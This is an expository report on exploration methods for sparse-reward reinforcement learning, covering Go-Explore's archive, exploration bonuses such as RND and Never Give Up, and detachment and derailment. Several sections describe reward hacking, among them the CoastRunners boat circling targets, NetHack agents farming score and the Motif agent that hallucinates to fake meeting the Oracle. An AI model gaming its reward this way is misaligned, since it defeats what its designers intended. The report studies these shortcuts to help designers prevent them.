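# Exploration methods for sparse-reward reinforcement learning and the unintended shortcuts they find

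## What sparse rewards are and why ordinary learning fails on them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This works well when reward comes often. In some tasks, reward is so rare that a program acting at random never receives any, so it has nothing to learn from. One family of methods for such tasks explores first and learns afterwards. The best known is *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to them and explores onward. Search of this kind also finds bugs and loopholes, some of which earn more reward than the intended task.

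### Agents, rewards and policies

The learning program is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) illustrates these terms with a car-racing game. At each time step, the agent receives the state, the current configuration of the game, and chooses an action, such as steering left. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. To make the agent hurry, the designer gives it a negative reward, say −1, at every step until the car crosses the finish line. Total reward is the agent's only measure of success, so a 150-step race, which totals −150, is better than a 200-step race, which totals −200.

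That total is the return. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now, and one 500 steps ahead counts for less than 0.01. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each action. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return. An episode is one try from the starting state to the end, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way.

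The racing example rests on what Sasikumar, following Richard Sutton, calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that a designer can in principle express any goal as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. The hypothesis does not guarantee that the reward a designer has written expresses the goal, or that an agent can find that reward.

### Sparse and deceptive rewards

A reward is sparse when it arrives only after a long run of correct actions. For Ecoffet and colleagues, that means hundreds of actions or more between rewards. A reward is deceptive when pursuing it in the short term leads away from the highest total. Their example is a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few and far apart, so a reward for finding one is sparse. If the designers also add a seemingly sensible penalty for damage to the robot, the reward becomes deceptive, because moving about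 causes damage long before it leads to a survivor. The robot may then learn to stay where it is.

Two Atari games from the early 1980s have become the standard tests. In one, Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding enemies and traps. The first level alone has 24 rooms, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes the game as perhaps the hardest in the Atari collection that researchers use. To earn even the first reward, a key in the opening room, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. Later rewards can be hundreds of precise actions apart.

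Pitfall is harder still. It has only 32 positive rewards, spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. An agent that wanders therefore loses points well before it gains any, so standing still, which scores zero, is better than anything it has experienced so far. Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents trained with ordinary algorithms stand motionless near the start of the game or shuffle back and forth. The reward in Pitfall is thus both sparse and deceptive, whereas the main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge is the distance between rewards.

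Ordinary algorithms still failed when they had more experience. Ecoffet and colleagues surveyed well-known algorithms trained on up to 22 billion frames of play. None scored above 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge or finished its first level, and none scored above zero on Pitfall. The survey excluded agents that had learned from human demonstrations and agents tested on a game with no randomness. Algorithms that add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching novel states, did better on Montezuma's Revenge but no better on Pitfall.

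### Exploration by random action

These algorithms fail when rewards are sparse because they have to find the first reward by luck. The agent takes random actions, and the algorithm makes any that lead to a reward more likely in future, as *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes. In ε-greedy exploration, a common version, the agent usually chooses the action it currently rates best and occasionally a random one.

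How much luck an agent needs to reach the reward depends on the length of the path. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) uses a toy environment, the Blind Cliffwalk, in which this is easy to calculate. It can be pictured as a corridor of n steps with two actions at each step. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward, worth 1, is at the far end. Nothing the agent learns at one step helps with the next.

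An agent that picks actions at random completes the corridor with probability 2^-n. For a corridor of 30 steps, that is about one success in a billion tries. Half of the tries end at the first step and the average try lasts about two actions, so the agent should expect to take about two billion actions before its first reward. It would need about a million tries for a 20-step corridor and about a trillion for a 40-step one.

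The corridor's length is only part of the difficulty. A try that fails at step 29 earns the same zero reward as one that fails at step 1, so a near miss doesn't change the policy. If the designer instead gave a point for each right step in the same corridor, an agent that remembered which actions earned points would waste at most one try per step, and would know the whole corridor after about 15 failures on average.

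Real games are easier than the corridor in that many wrong moves do no harm and several routes may lead to the same place, but the probabilities of the required steps still multiply. Salimans and Chen break the chance of reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge into the chances of completing five stages: the two ladders down, the rope, the skull and the last ladder. If each stage succeeded one time in ten, all five would succeed in a row once in 100,000 attempts. They found that uniformly random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. A fast computer can play that many steps, but this gets the agent only as far as the first key.

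The problem also occurs outside old video games. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a simulated robot arm must pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, trained on this task for a billion frames without encountering a reward. Planning ahead does not solve the problem either. UCT, a tree-search method that can try out moves in the game emulator before committing to one, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many possible states to search.

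OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) separates two problems. The exploration problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads to reward. The learning problem is to remember that sequence and generalise it to slightly different situations. Salimans and Chen removed most of the exploration problem by starting the agent from points along a recorded human game, and PPO then reached 74,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. This is good evidence that finding the reward is the harder problem in this game, and it is the reason to treat the two problems separately, as Go-Explore and its relatives do.

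### The reward as written and the objective behind it

Designers often respond to a sparse reward by writing a denser one. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward for arriving is sparse, while a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the machine gives feedback at every step. The distance reward is deceptive, however, because it can lead the robot into a dead end. It may also teach the robot to knock over furniture or drive through a wall, because it leaves out the designer's wish to keep the house undamaged.

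In this report, a shortcut is a behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task. Earning reward this way is usually called reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players without having to finish the race, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

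DeepMind (2020) later presented the green blocks in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, however, the reward was the game's score, so nobody had to tamper with the game to create the loophole. The scoring had worked well enough for human players because they also wanted to win.

NetHack is a clear example of how sparse rewards can lead to reward hacking. In this dungeon game, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and bring it back up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, explains that winning is easy to detect but so rare that a reward for winning alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects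 gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

A formal definition makes the idea more exact. Skalse and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

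J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

In CoastRunners, let R be the game's score and R′ a reward for finishing the race quickly. Circling in the lagoon earns more reward than racing under R but less under R′, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they disagree on the ranking of even two policies, including poor ones that no training run would settle on. A pair can therefore be hackable even if a given agent never hacks it. Hackability also depends on which policies are considered, since adding policies can make an unhackable pair hackable but never the reverse. An agent that cannot leave the first room is in effect choosing from a very small set of policies.

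### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the rules but is rewarded for the wrong behavior, as in CoastRunners. In the second, the environment is flawed. The reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets the agent collect it without meeting the challenge. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the second kind similarly: the reward stays fixed, but two policies rank in opposite orders under two versions of the environment's dynamics. A policy that does better than another in a faulty simulator but worse in the real environment fits this definition.

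Both kinds appeared in experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which teams of agents fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. When the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, agents facing opponents with regenerating shields learned to exploit a flaw in the reward by letting the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In early experiments without such intermediate rewards, the agents ran out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The designers fixed this by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the designers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

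The boundary is necessarily fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together make up the task. The CoastRunners boat, for example, would probably not have circled on a course without a lagoon. Other classifications draw different lines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by what the agent exploits and puts the evaluator, such as a model that grades the agent's work, in a separate class from the environment. For games and simulators, the division into two works well enough, mainly because designers can use it to work out where to look for a fix.

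The StarCraft case also bears on whether designers can prevent reward hacking by dropping intermediate rewards, rewarding only the real goal and relying on better exploration to find it. This removes one source of loopholes, but flaws in the environment remain, and the search must reach parts of the environment that no designer has checked. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore reached such a part and found a little-known bug that yields unlimited points. A method that can find a distant goal may also find a distant loophole. The question is how often this happens, and whether designers can build methods that find such goals without also finding loopholes.

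## Exploration bonuses and how they fail

Before Go-Explore, the usual response to sparse rewards was to pay the agent for exploring. At each step t, the agent receives

r_t = e_t + β · i_t,

where e_t is the reward from the environment, i_t is the exploration bonus (also called intrinsic reward) and β sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus should shrink as states become familiar, so that in the end only the task's own reward matters. Methods differ mainly in how they measure familiarity.

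### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of the agent's visits to a state. A common bonus on the nth visit is 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Sasikumar traces such bonuses to the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, under which the agent acts as if the states it knows least are promising, and so learns whether they are. Some of these methods provably explore efficiently in small environments.

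Plain counts are useless in large environments. In an Atari game, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is still zero at the end of training and nearly every state earns the same bonus. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A model of the agent's past observations gives a screen the probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ after. If these probabilities behaved like frequencies, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N+1)/(n+1), where N is the number of visits to the screen and n is the total number of visits. Solving for N gives

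N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

When a screen resembles many earlier ones, seeing it hardly changes its estimated probability, so its pseudo-count is high even if the agent has never seen that exact screen before.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used prediction instead of counting. Their method, RND for short, has two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus:

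i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output is meaningless in itself, but the method works because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of another digit. Its error on the other digit fell as they added more examples of it. The error is therefore a rough measure of how often the agent has visited a state or similar ones.

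Agents rewarded only with this bonus found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Agents also rewarded with the game score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. One long run with both rewards visited all 24 rooms.

The choice of bonus may explain only part of this gain. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same underlying agent. The older pseudo-count bonus matched the newer ones, scoring about 5,000 points after 200 million frames. The benchmark's version of RND left out other techniques from the original RND paper, where most experiments ran for almost two billion frames.

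### Never Give Up and Agent57

Once the novelty of a state has worn off, these bonuses give the agent no reason to go back, even if something worthwhile lies beyond it. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, therefore combined two kinds of novelty. For novelty within an episode, the agent keeps a memory that starts empty each time, and the bonus is roughly 1/√n, with n estimated from how closely the current state resembles its nearest neighbours in the memory. A state that the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes counts as new again. For lifetime novelty, the agent uses the RND error, rescaled to a factor α. The bonus is the product

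i = i_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5).

The agent can receive up to five times the within-episode bonus for a state that is new to it, and it still receives the within-episode bonus, unmultiplied, for a thoroughly familiar one.

Since this bonus never disappears, it can distract the agent from the task. In Pong, an agent with a single exploratory policy averaged −9.4 points, while the agent it was built on scored 21.0 without any bonus. Badia and colleagues addressed this by training one network to represent 32 policies with different values of β, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained to maximize only the game's score, and it reached 19.6 in Pong.

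They also named two remaining weaknesses. The policies interfered with one another because they shared a network, and the right β differed from game to game. Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 successor, kept the bonus and addressed both. It estimates future game reward and future bonus with separate networks. It also chooses how exploratory to be in each episode with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option gives the most reward.

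### Detachment

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested in 2019 that bonus methods stall for two reasons, which they called detachment and derailment. Detachment means losing track of a promising area before exploring it fully. In their example, an agent starts every episode between two mazes. By chance it enters the west maze first, and the bonus draws it about halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze to the end.

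The unexplored half of the west maze would still give the agent a full bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the route there. The network has also been training on the east maze and has probably lost the ability to cross the west one, because neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting). The agent would have to learn the route again without the bonus it learned from the first time.

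Letting the bonus grow back slowly might not help, since the same sequence of events could repeat indefinitely. Keeping old experience for retraining could work in theory, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the replay buffer would have to be very large, which makes training unstable. Never Give Up restores the within-episode bonus at the start of every episode, so the route through the west maze is rewarded again each time. The network can still forget the route, however, whereas Go-Explore records it in an archive.

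### Derailment

Derailment happens when an agent fails to return to a known state because exploratory actions interrupt its path. A bonus encourages the agent to return to a rare state, but the agent still relies on random actions to discover anything new, and it takes some of those actions before it gets back.

Suppose the rare state is 200 precise steps from the start, and each step has a 1% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt. The agent reaches the state with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. For a state 500 steps away, the probability is about 0.7%.

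Cutting the randomness to 0.1% raises the chance of reaching the nearer state to 82%, but the agent then barely explores. Its chance of taking even one random action in the next 100 steps falls from 63% to below 10%. The chance of both arriving and then exploring is about 8% at either rate, and only 15% at the best rate, which is about 0.4%. An agent that took no random actions on the way and many after arriving would explore on nearly every attempt.

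Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) consider two ways to avoid the trade-off between exploring randomly and acting precisely. The first, which designers often use, is to start training with a lot of randomness and reduce it over time. But then the agent can reach states that require precision only when it has almost stopped exploring. The second is to train a policy to act decisively in familiar places and randomly in new ones. However, neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any they have seen. The usual correction is to reward varied actions, but this reward applies along the whole path, so it brings back the trade-off.

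### Evidence for the two hypotheses

The most direct evidence comes from the simulated robot arm that has to put an object on a shelf. As a control, Ecoffet and colleagues trained PPO with a 1/√n bonus, where n is the number of visits to a group of similar states, using the same groups as Go-Explore. PPO never found a reward in ten runs of two billion frames for each of four target shelves. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves with far less experience.

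They then analysed 20 of the control runs. In all 20, the arm touched the object and closed its gripper around it at least once. In 18, it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it. Of the other two, one never lifted the object, and the other lifted it less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. Grasping states were often among the rarest and so earned some of the largest bonuses, yet the agent seldom returned to them.

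Ecoffet and colleagues take this as evidence that derailment was the main cause of the failure. However, the same counts would appear if PPO was slow to learn a difficult movement, whether or not random actions interfered. Running the trained agents with their randomness switched off would help to distinguish the two explanations. Go-Explore's success doesn't show which is correct, because it returned to earlier states by restoring the simulator and so never had to learn to grasp reliably during exploration.

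Both detachment and derailment remain hypotheses, and the failures may have other causes. Burda and colleagues give one for Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish the level, players need two keys for the last two doors, so they must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss. An agent with a perfect memory and no random actions would face the same problem.

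Little independent evidence supports either idea. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, discusses both as limits of bonus methods but credits them to Ecoffet and colleagues. The closest to an independent test is an experiment in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which studied forgetting in the bonus, not in the policy. In the Atari game James Bond, every episode opens on the same screen, so the RND bonus for that screen should fall steadily, but it rose. Hwang and colleagues explain that as the agent survived longer, the predictor trained on more screens between openings and forgot the opening screen.

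Hwang and colleagues tested how decaying visit counts affect an agent with a 1/√n bonus in a grid world of six rooms. With no decay, the average reward reached 0.6 within 10 million steps. The agent did worse when the counts shrank by 0.05% at every iteration, and it earned almost nothing at 0.1%. This supports the view that a bonus that grows back doesn't cure detachment, but it doesn't show how often agents lose track of promising areas in the first place. Their remedy is to train separate predictors for different parts of the environment and recall the right one when the agent returns, which improved scores in Atari games with varied scenery.

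### The noisy television

An exploration bonus is itself a hand-written reward, so an agent can earn it without exploring. The standard thought experiment is a television that shows static. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, the agent does best by staying in front of the screen, because the static never becomes predictable.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. For comparison with RND, they built an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next observation. They tested it with sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action with 25% probability. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether the game would repeat its last step and carry it across, so the prediction error stayed high.

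RND avoids this trap because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation. But the observations can still change endlessly. Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change to random colours at every step. An RND agent learned to avoid the walls, which end the episode, but otherwise it could move back and forth, since every step produced a new image.

Badia and colleagues' agent explored the maze thoroughly because its memory left out the wall colours. They had trained a network to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. Wall colours don't help with that, so training didn't encourage the network to represent them. For the same reason, the network can miss anything that an action affects only several steps later. The RND factor in the bonus doesn't filter out irrelevant details in this way. In Pitfall, the single-policy agent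 averaged 15,200 points without that factor and 9,400 with it, though the scores varied widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suspect that the on-screen timer was one cause of the lower score, since it makes every moment look new.

Simple bonuses have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues recount how Whidden trained an agent to play the role-playing game Pokémon Red with a reward for each screen that differed sufficiently from all the stored ones. The agent left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This was an easy case because the designer could see what the agent was looking at. A higher threshold may also hide small changes that matter, such as an item appearing in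 a menu. Dharna and colleagues suggest giving the agent more abstract observations instead, but warn that it might then find another source of endless novelty at that higher level.

Exploration bonuses can also produce such habits without noise. After RND agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

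### Paying for knowledge instead of surprise

Many recent proposals start from the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with experience, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and does not. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that some bonuses never fade in noisy environments because they mix the two, and that a good bonus should separate them and fall to zero once the agent has learned how its environment works.

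One way to keep an agent from being drawn to unpredictable noise, such as TV static, is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the agent's predictions. Its predictions of static stop improving, so the bonus ends. The idea goes back to the early 1990s. Burda and colleagues considered it in 2018 and judged that such methods required too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revisits the idea as a noise-robust bonus.

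*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that exploration bonuses can fail even when they are well tuned. It describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display off. Play keeps the display on, showing digits and colours generated by a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

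Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects can then simulate the display for itself, whereas an agent that plays cannot work out whether the alarm will ever ring, because it may still ring after any period of silence. Yet over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count-based bonus in this example chooses play, because 1/√n favours variety. A hundred observations of one kind give a total bonus of about 19, while 25 observations of each of four kinds give about 35. Policies that maximise a reward for surprising observations also choose play.

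Even some rewards for gaining information fail, because the total can depend on how the evidence is spread over time as well as on how much there is. Viteri and colleagues prove that one standard measure, the total information gained without discounting, is always higher for a policy that explores strictly better, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. To compute this measure, the agent needs an explicit list of possible worlds, which is hard to supply for a video game. The proofs also concern the policies that score best on each bonus, and a real training run may produce a different policy.

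### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

In the strangest of these cases, the loophole was in the task's reward, so a better measure of novelty would not have prevented it. *Motif* (2023), by Klissarov and colleagues, used a language model, Llama 2, to supply the bonus for an agent playing NetHack. The model compared pairs of messages from the game and chose the one that looked more like progress. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices and added it to the task's reward. In the hardest task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

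The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts (Dharna and colleagues give 40%), but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, then kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached a monster without attacking and waited until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check used only the monster's appearance, so the agent received the reward.

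An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. The bonus, which had no loophole of its own here, gave the agent the skills to reach a flaw that weaker agents had not come across. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but the two together produced the exploit.

The outcome also depended on the exact wording of the instructions to the language model. When the researchers reworded them without really changing their meaning, the new agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. They also tested a version of the task in which success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and *Motif* still did well, though with a lower success rate.

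## How an archive stores, groups and selects states

Go-Explore's archive stores the route to each promising state, so the algorithm does not need a neural network to remember it. The original version trains no network during exploration.

### The exploration loop

The archive starts with a single entry, the beginning of the game. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive. A cell is a group of similar states that the archive treats as one entry.
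2. Return to the state stored for that cell, without exploratory actions on the way.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Map each state reached to a cell.
5. Update the archive by adding new cells and replacing entries for which a better trajectory has turned up.

In the 2019 version by Ecoffet and colleagues, each entry holds the full list of actions that led from the start to the cell, a saved copy of the simulator's state, the score collected on the way and the length of the trajectory. Loading the saved copy is the quickest of several ways to return to the cell.

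A new trajectory to a cell replaces the stored one if it has a higher score, or the same score and a shorter path. For example, if the stored trajectory earns 400 points in 900 actions, one that earns 400 points in 850 actions would replace it, as would one that earns 500 points in 3,000. Other cells that the agent first reached through this one keep their old trajectories, because the new state may differ slightly from the old one and the actions that followed might no longer work.

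In step 3, the agent explores by taking 100 random actions. At each one, it repeats the previous action with 95% probability, which helps it move in a consistent direction. Each action lasts four game frames, so the agent typically holds a direction for a little over a second and explores for less than seven seconds in all. If the episode ends early, the algorithm stops there and ignores the fatal action. Random actions are enough because they only have to get the agent from a stored state to the next cell.

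### Choosing where to explore from

Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) select a cell with a probability proportional to its weight,

W = 1 / √(C + 1),

where C is the number of rounds of exploration that have passed through the cell.

The weight falls with repeated visits, much as the 1/√n exploration bonus does, but it sets the probability of selecting a cell rather than a reward, so no network has to learn from it. The archive prevents detachment because it keeps rarely visited cells available for selection. In the two-maze example, the cell halfway through the west maze keeps its low count however long the agent spends in the east maze, so the algorithm eventually selects it again.

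No state's selection weight ever reaches zero, because another round of random actions from that state might always find a new exit. An ordinary graph search can mark a state as finished once it has followed every exit, but here the full set of exits is unknown.

The 2019 version used a more complicated rule. For Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the weight was roughly

1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times seen),

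with small constants that prevent division by zero. Because of those constants, a new cell that the algorithm has never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. After one choice the weight falls to about 1.3, and after a hundred it is close to 1. In effect, the algorithm tried each new cell fairly soon and then chose almost uniformly.

If cells contain information about the game, the selection weights can also use it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a cell gained weight if a neighbouring position was missing from the archive or if no stored cell at the same position held more keys. Its weight was divided by ten for each level it was below the highest level reached. Considering neighbours greatly improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall. Some later systems use a language model to choose the cell.

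### The corridor with an archive

An archive can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs to reach the reward in the 30-step corridor. Without one, the agent needs about a billion tries, because a single wrong action sends it back to the entrance.

Now suppose that each step is a cell, that the algorithm chooses uniformly among the stored cells and that the agent takes one action per try. When the archive holds k cells, only the furthest one can lead to something new. The algorithm chooses it with probability 1/k, and the agent then takes the correct action with probability 1/2, so progress takes 2k tries on average. The archive grows from one cell to 30 before the last correct action reaches the reward. The expected total is

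2·1 + 2·2 + … + 2·30 = 930 tries.

A corridor of n steps takes n(n + 1) tries in total, so a 40-step corridor takes 1,640, compared with about a trillion without an archive. Each try takes one action if the algorithm can load a saved state. If the agent has to replay the stored actions first, the 30-step corridor takes 9,920 actions on average, still far fewer than the two billion needed without an archive.

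Always choosing the newest cell would take only 60 tries here, fewer than choosing uniformly. But in a game with branching paths, the newest cell may be a dead end, and an algorithm that always chose it would get stuck there.

The number of attempts saved depends on how finely the cells divide the corridor. Suppose each cell covers ten steps and the agent explores until the episode ends. All scores before the end are zero, so the replacement rule keeps the shortest path to each cell, and the stored state is always the cell's first step. To reach the next cell, the agent must take ten correct actions in a row, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. The expected total for three cells is about 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3), or 6,144 attempts. With two cells of 15 steps, the total is about 98,000, and with a single cell it is a billion again.

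### Cells made from shrunken images

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) explain in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that a good grouping merges states too similar to be worth exploring separately and keeps meaningfully different ones apart. They add that the more states a cell merges, the more intelligently the agent has to explore to reach another cell, as in the coarse corridor.

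The first version of Go-Explore converted each frame of the game to greyscale, shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels and reduced the brightness to eight levels. It put two frames in the same cell if the resulting images were identical. This required no knowledge of the game's rules, but Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the image size and the number of brightness levels by trying many combinations.

The 2021 version adjusts the width w, the height h and the number of brightness levels d automatically as exploration proceeds. At regular intervals, a random search proposes new values and applies them to a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames. It rates the result by

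O(p, n) = H_n(p) / L(n, T)

and keeps the values with the highest rating. Here n is the number of cells that the sample falls into, and T is a target for that number, set as a fixed fraction of the sample. The list p = (p_1, …, p_n) gives the share of the frames in each cell. The numerator measures how evenly the frames fill the cells:

H_n(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n) / log n.

It equals 1 if every cell holds the same number of frames and approaches 0 if nearly all the frames are in one. The denominator measures how far the number of cells is from the target:

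L(n, T) = √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

With a target of 1,000 cells, H, L and O are all 1 if the frames fill exactly 1,000 cells evenly. If half the frames fall into one cell and the rest fill the other 999 evenly, H and O both drop to 0.60. If the frames fill 4,000 cells evenly, L is 2 and O is 0.5.

The penalty L grows without limit when there are too many cells, but never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, when there are too few. Ten evenly filled cells would therefore score 0.71, which is better than 4,000 evenly filled cells would score. The formula relies largely on the evenness term to rule out very coarse groupings, which works as long as coarse cells fill unevenly.

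When the values change, the algorithm converts the existing archive to the new cells. If more than 50,000 cells remain, it runs one more round of exploration and then chooses the values again.

### Cells made from domain knowledge

Designers can also choose which features distinguish one state from another. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues defined a cell by the level, the room, the agent's position on a coarse grid and the rooms where it had found the keys it was holding. For Pitfall, they used only the room and the position.

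Short hand-written programs extracted this information from the screen. In both games, searching for pixels with a red value of 228 is enough to locate the character. A sudden jump from one edge of the screen to the other shows that the character has changed rooms. For the robot arm that puts an object on a shelf, the cells came from the simulator's internal state. Each cell recorded the gripper's position in blocks half a metre wide, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, for shelves with doors, the positions of the door and latch.

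With such cells, exploration in Montezuma's Revenge found an average of 238 rooms over several levels, compared with 35 for the tiny pictures, and used half as many frames. In Pitfall, it found all 255 rooms, compared with about 22.

However, the designers of the cells have to know which features matter. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, point out that an agent may fail to explore at all if its cells leave out something important. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, where including the keys in the cells increases exploration by several orders of magnitude. They also tested a Go-Explore variant on a robot arm, using a plain grid of gripper and object positions as cells. Even though they had tuned the grid size, the agent never learned to grasp the object and explored only slightly better than a random agent. They suspect that the much better robot results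 of Ecoffet and colleagues owe a lot to careful cell design. But the two experiments differed in other ways, since Gallouédec and Dellandréa's variant had to learn a policy for returning to its cells and could not load saved states.

### Look-alike rooms and full memory

The way states are grouped can stop exploration, as happened in Pitfall. When the algorithm grouped states using the tiny pictures that had worked in Montezuma's Revenge, it found most of its cells in the first 500 million frames, found very few afterwards, and never found a reward.

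Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the many rooms in different parts of Pitfall that contain exactly the same objects and hazards, such as a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion. When the agent enters the second of two such rooms, the tiny pictures of it can match cells already in the archive. The new trajectory is longer and has no higher score, so the replacement rule discards it. The agent then cannot start from the second room, which makes anything beyond it much harder to find.

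Finer pictures helped only a little. With 16 brightness levels, the algorithm found up to 30 rooms but no reward. The number of cells kept growing until the runs used up the 50 gigabytes of memory on their machines, the first after about 500 million frames. A room number solves the problem because it separates rooms that look identical, but the algorithm can work out that number only by tracking every change of screen since the start. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that cells could take earlier observations into account more generally. But look-alike rooms were only part of the problem, since the adaptive version of 2021 found rewards in Pitfall using only shrunken images.

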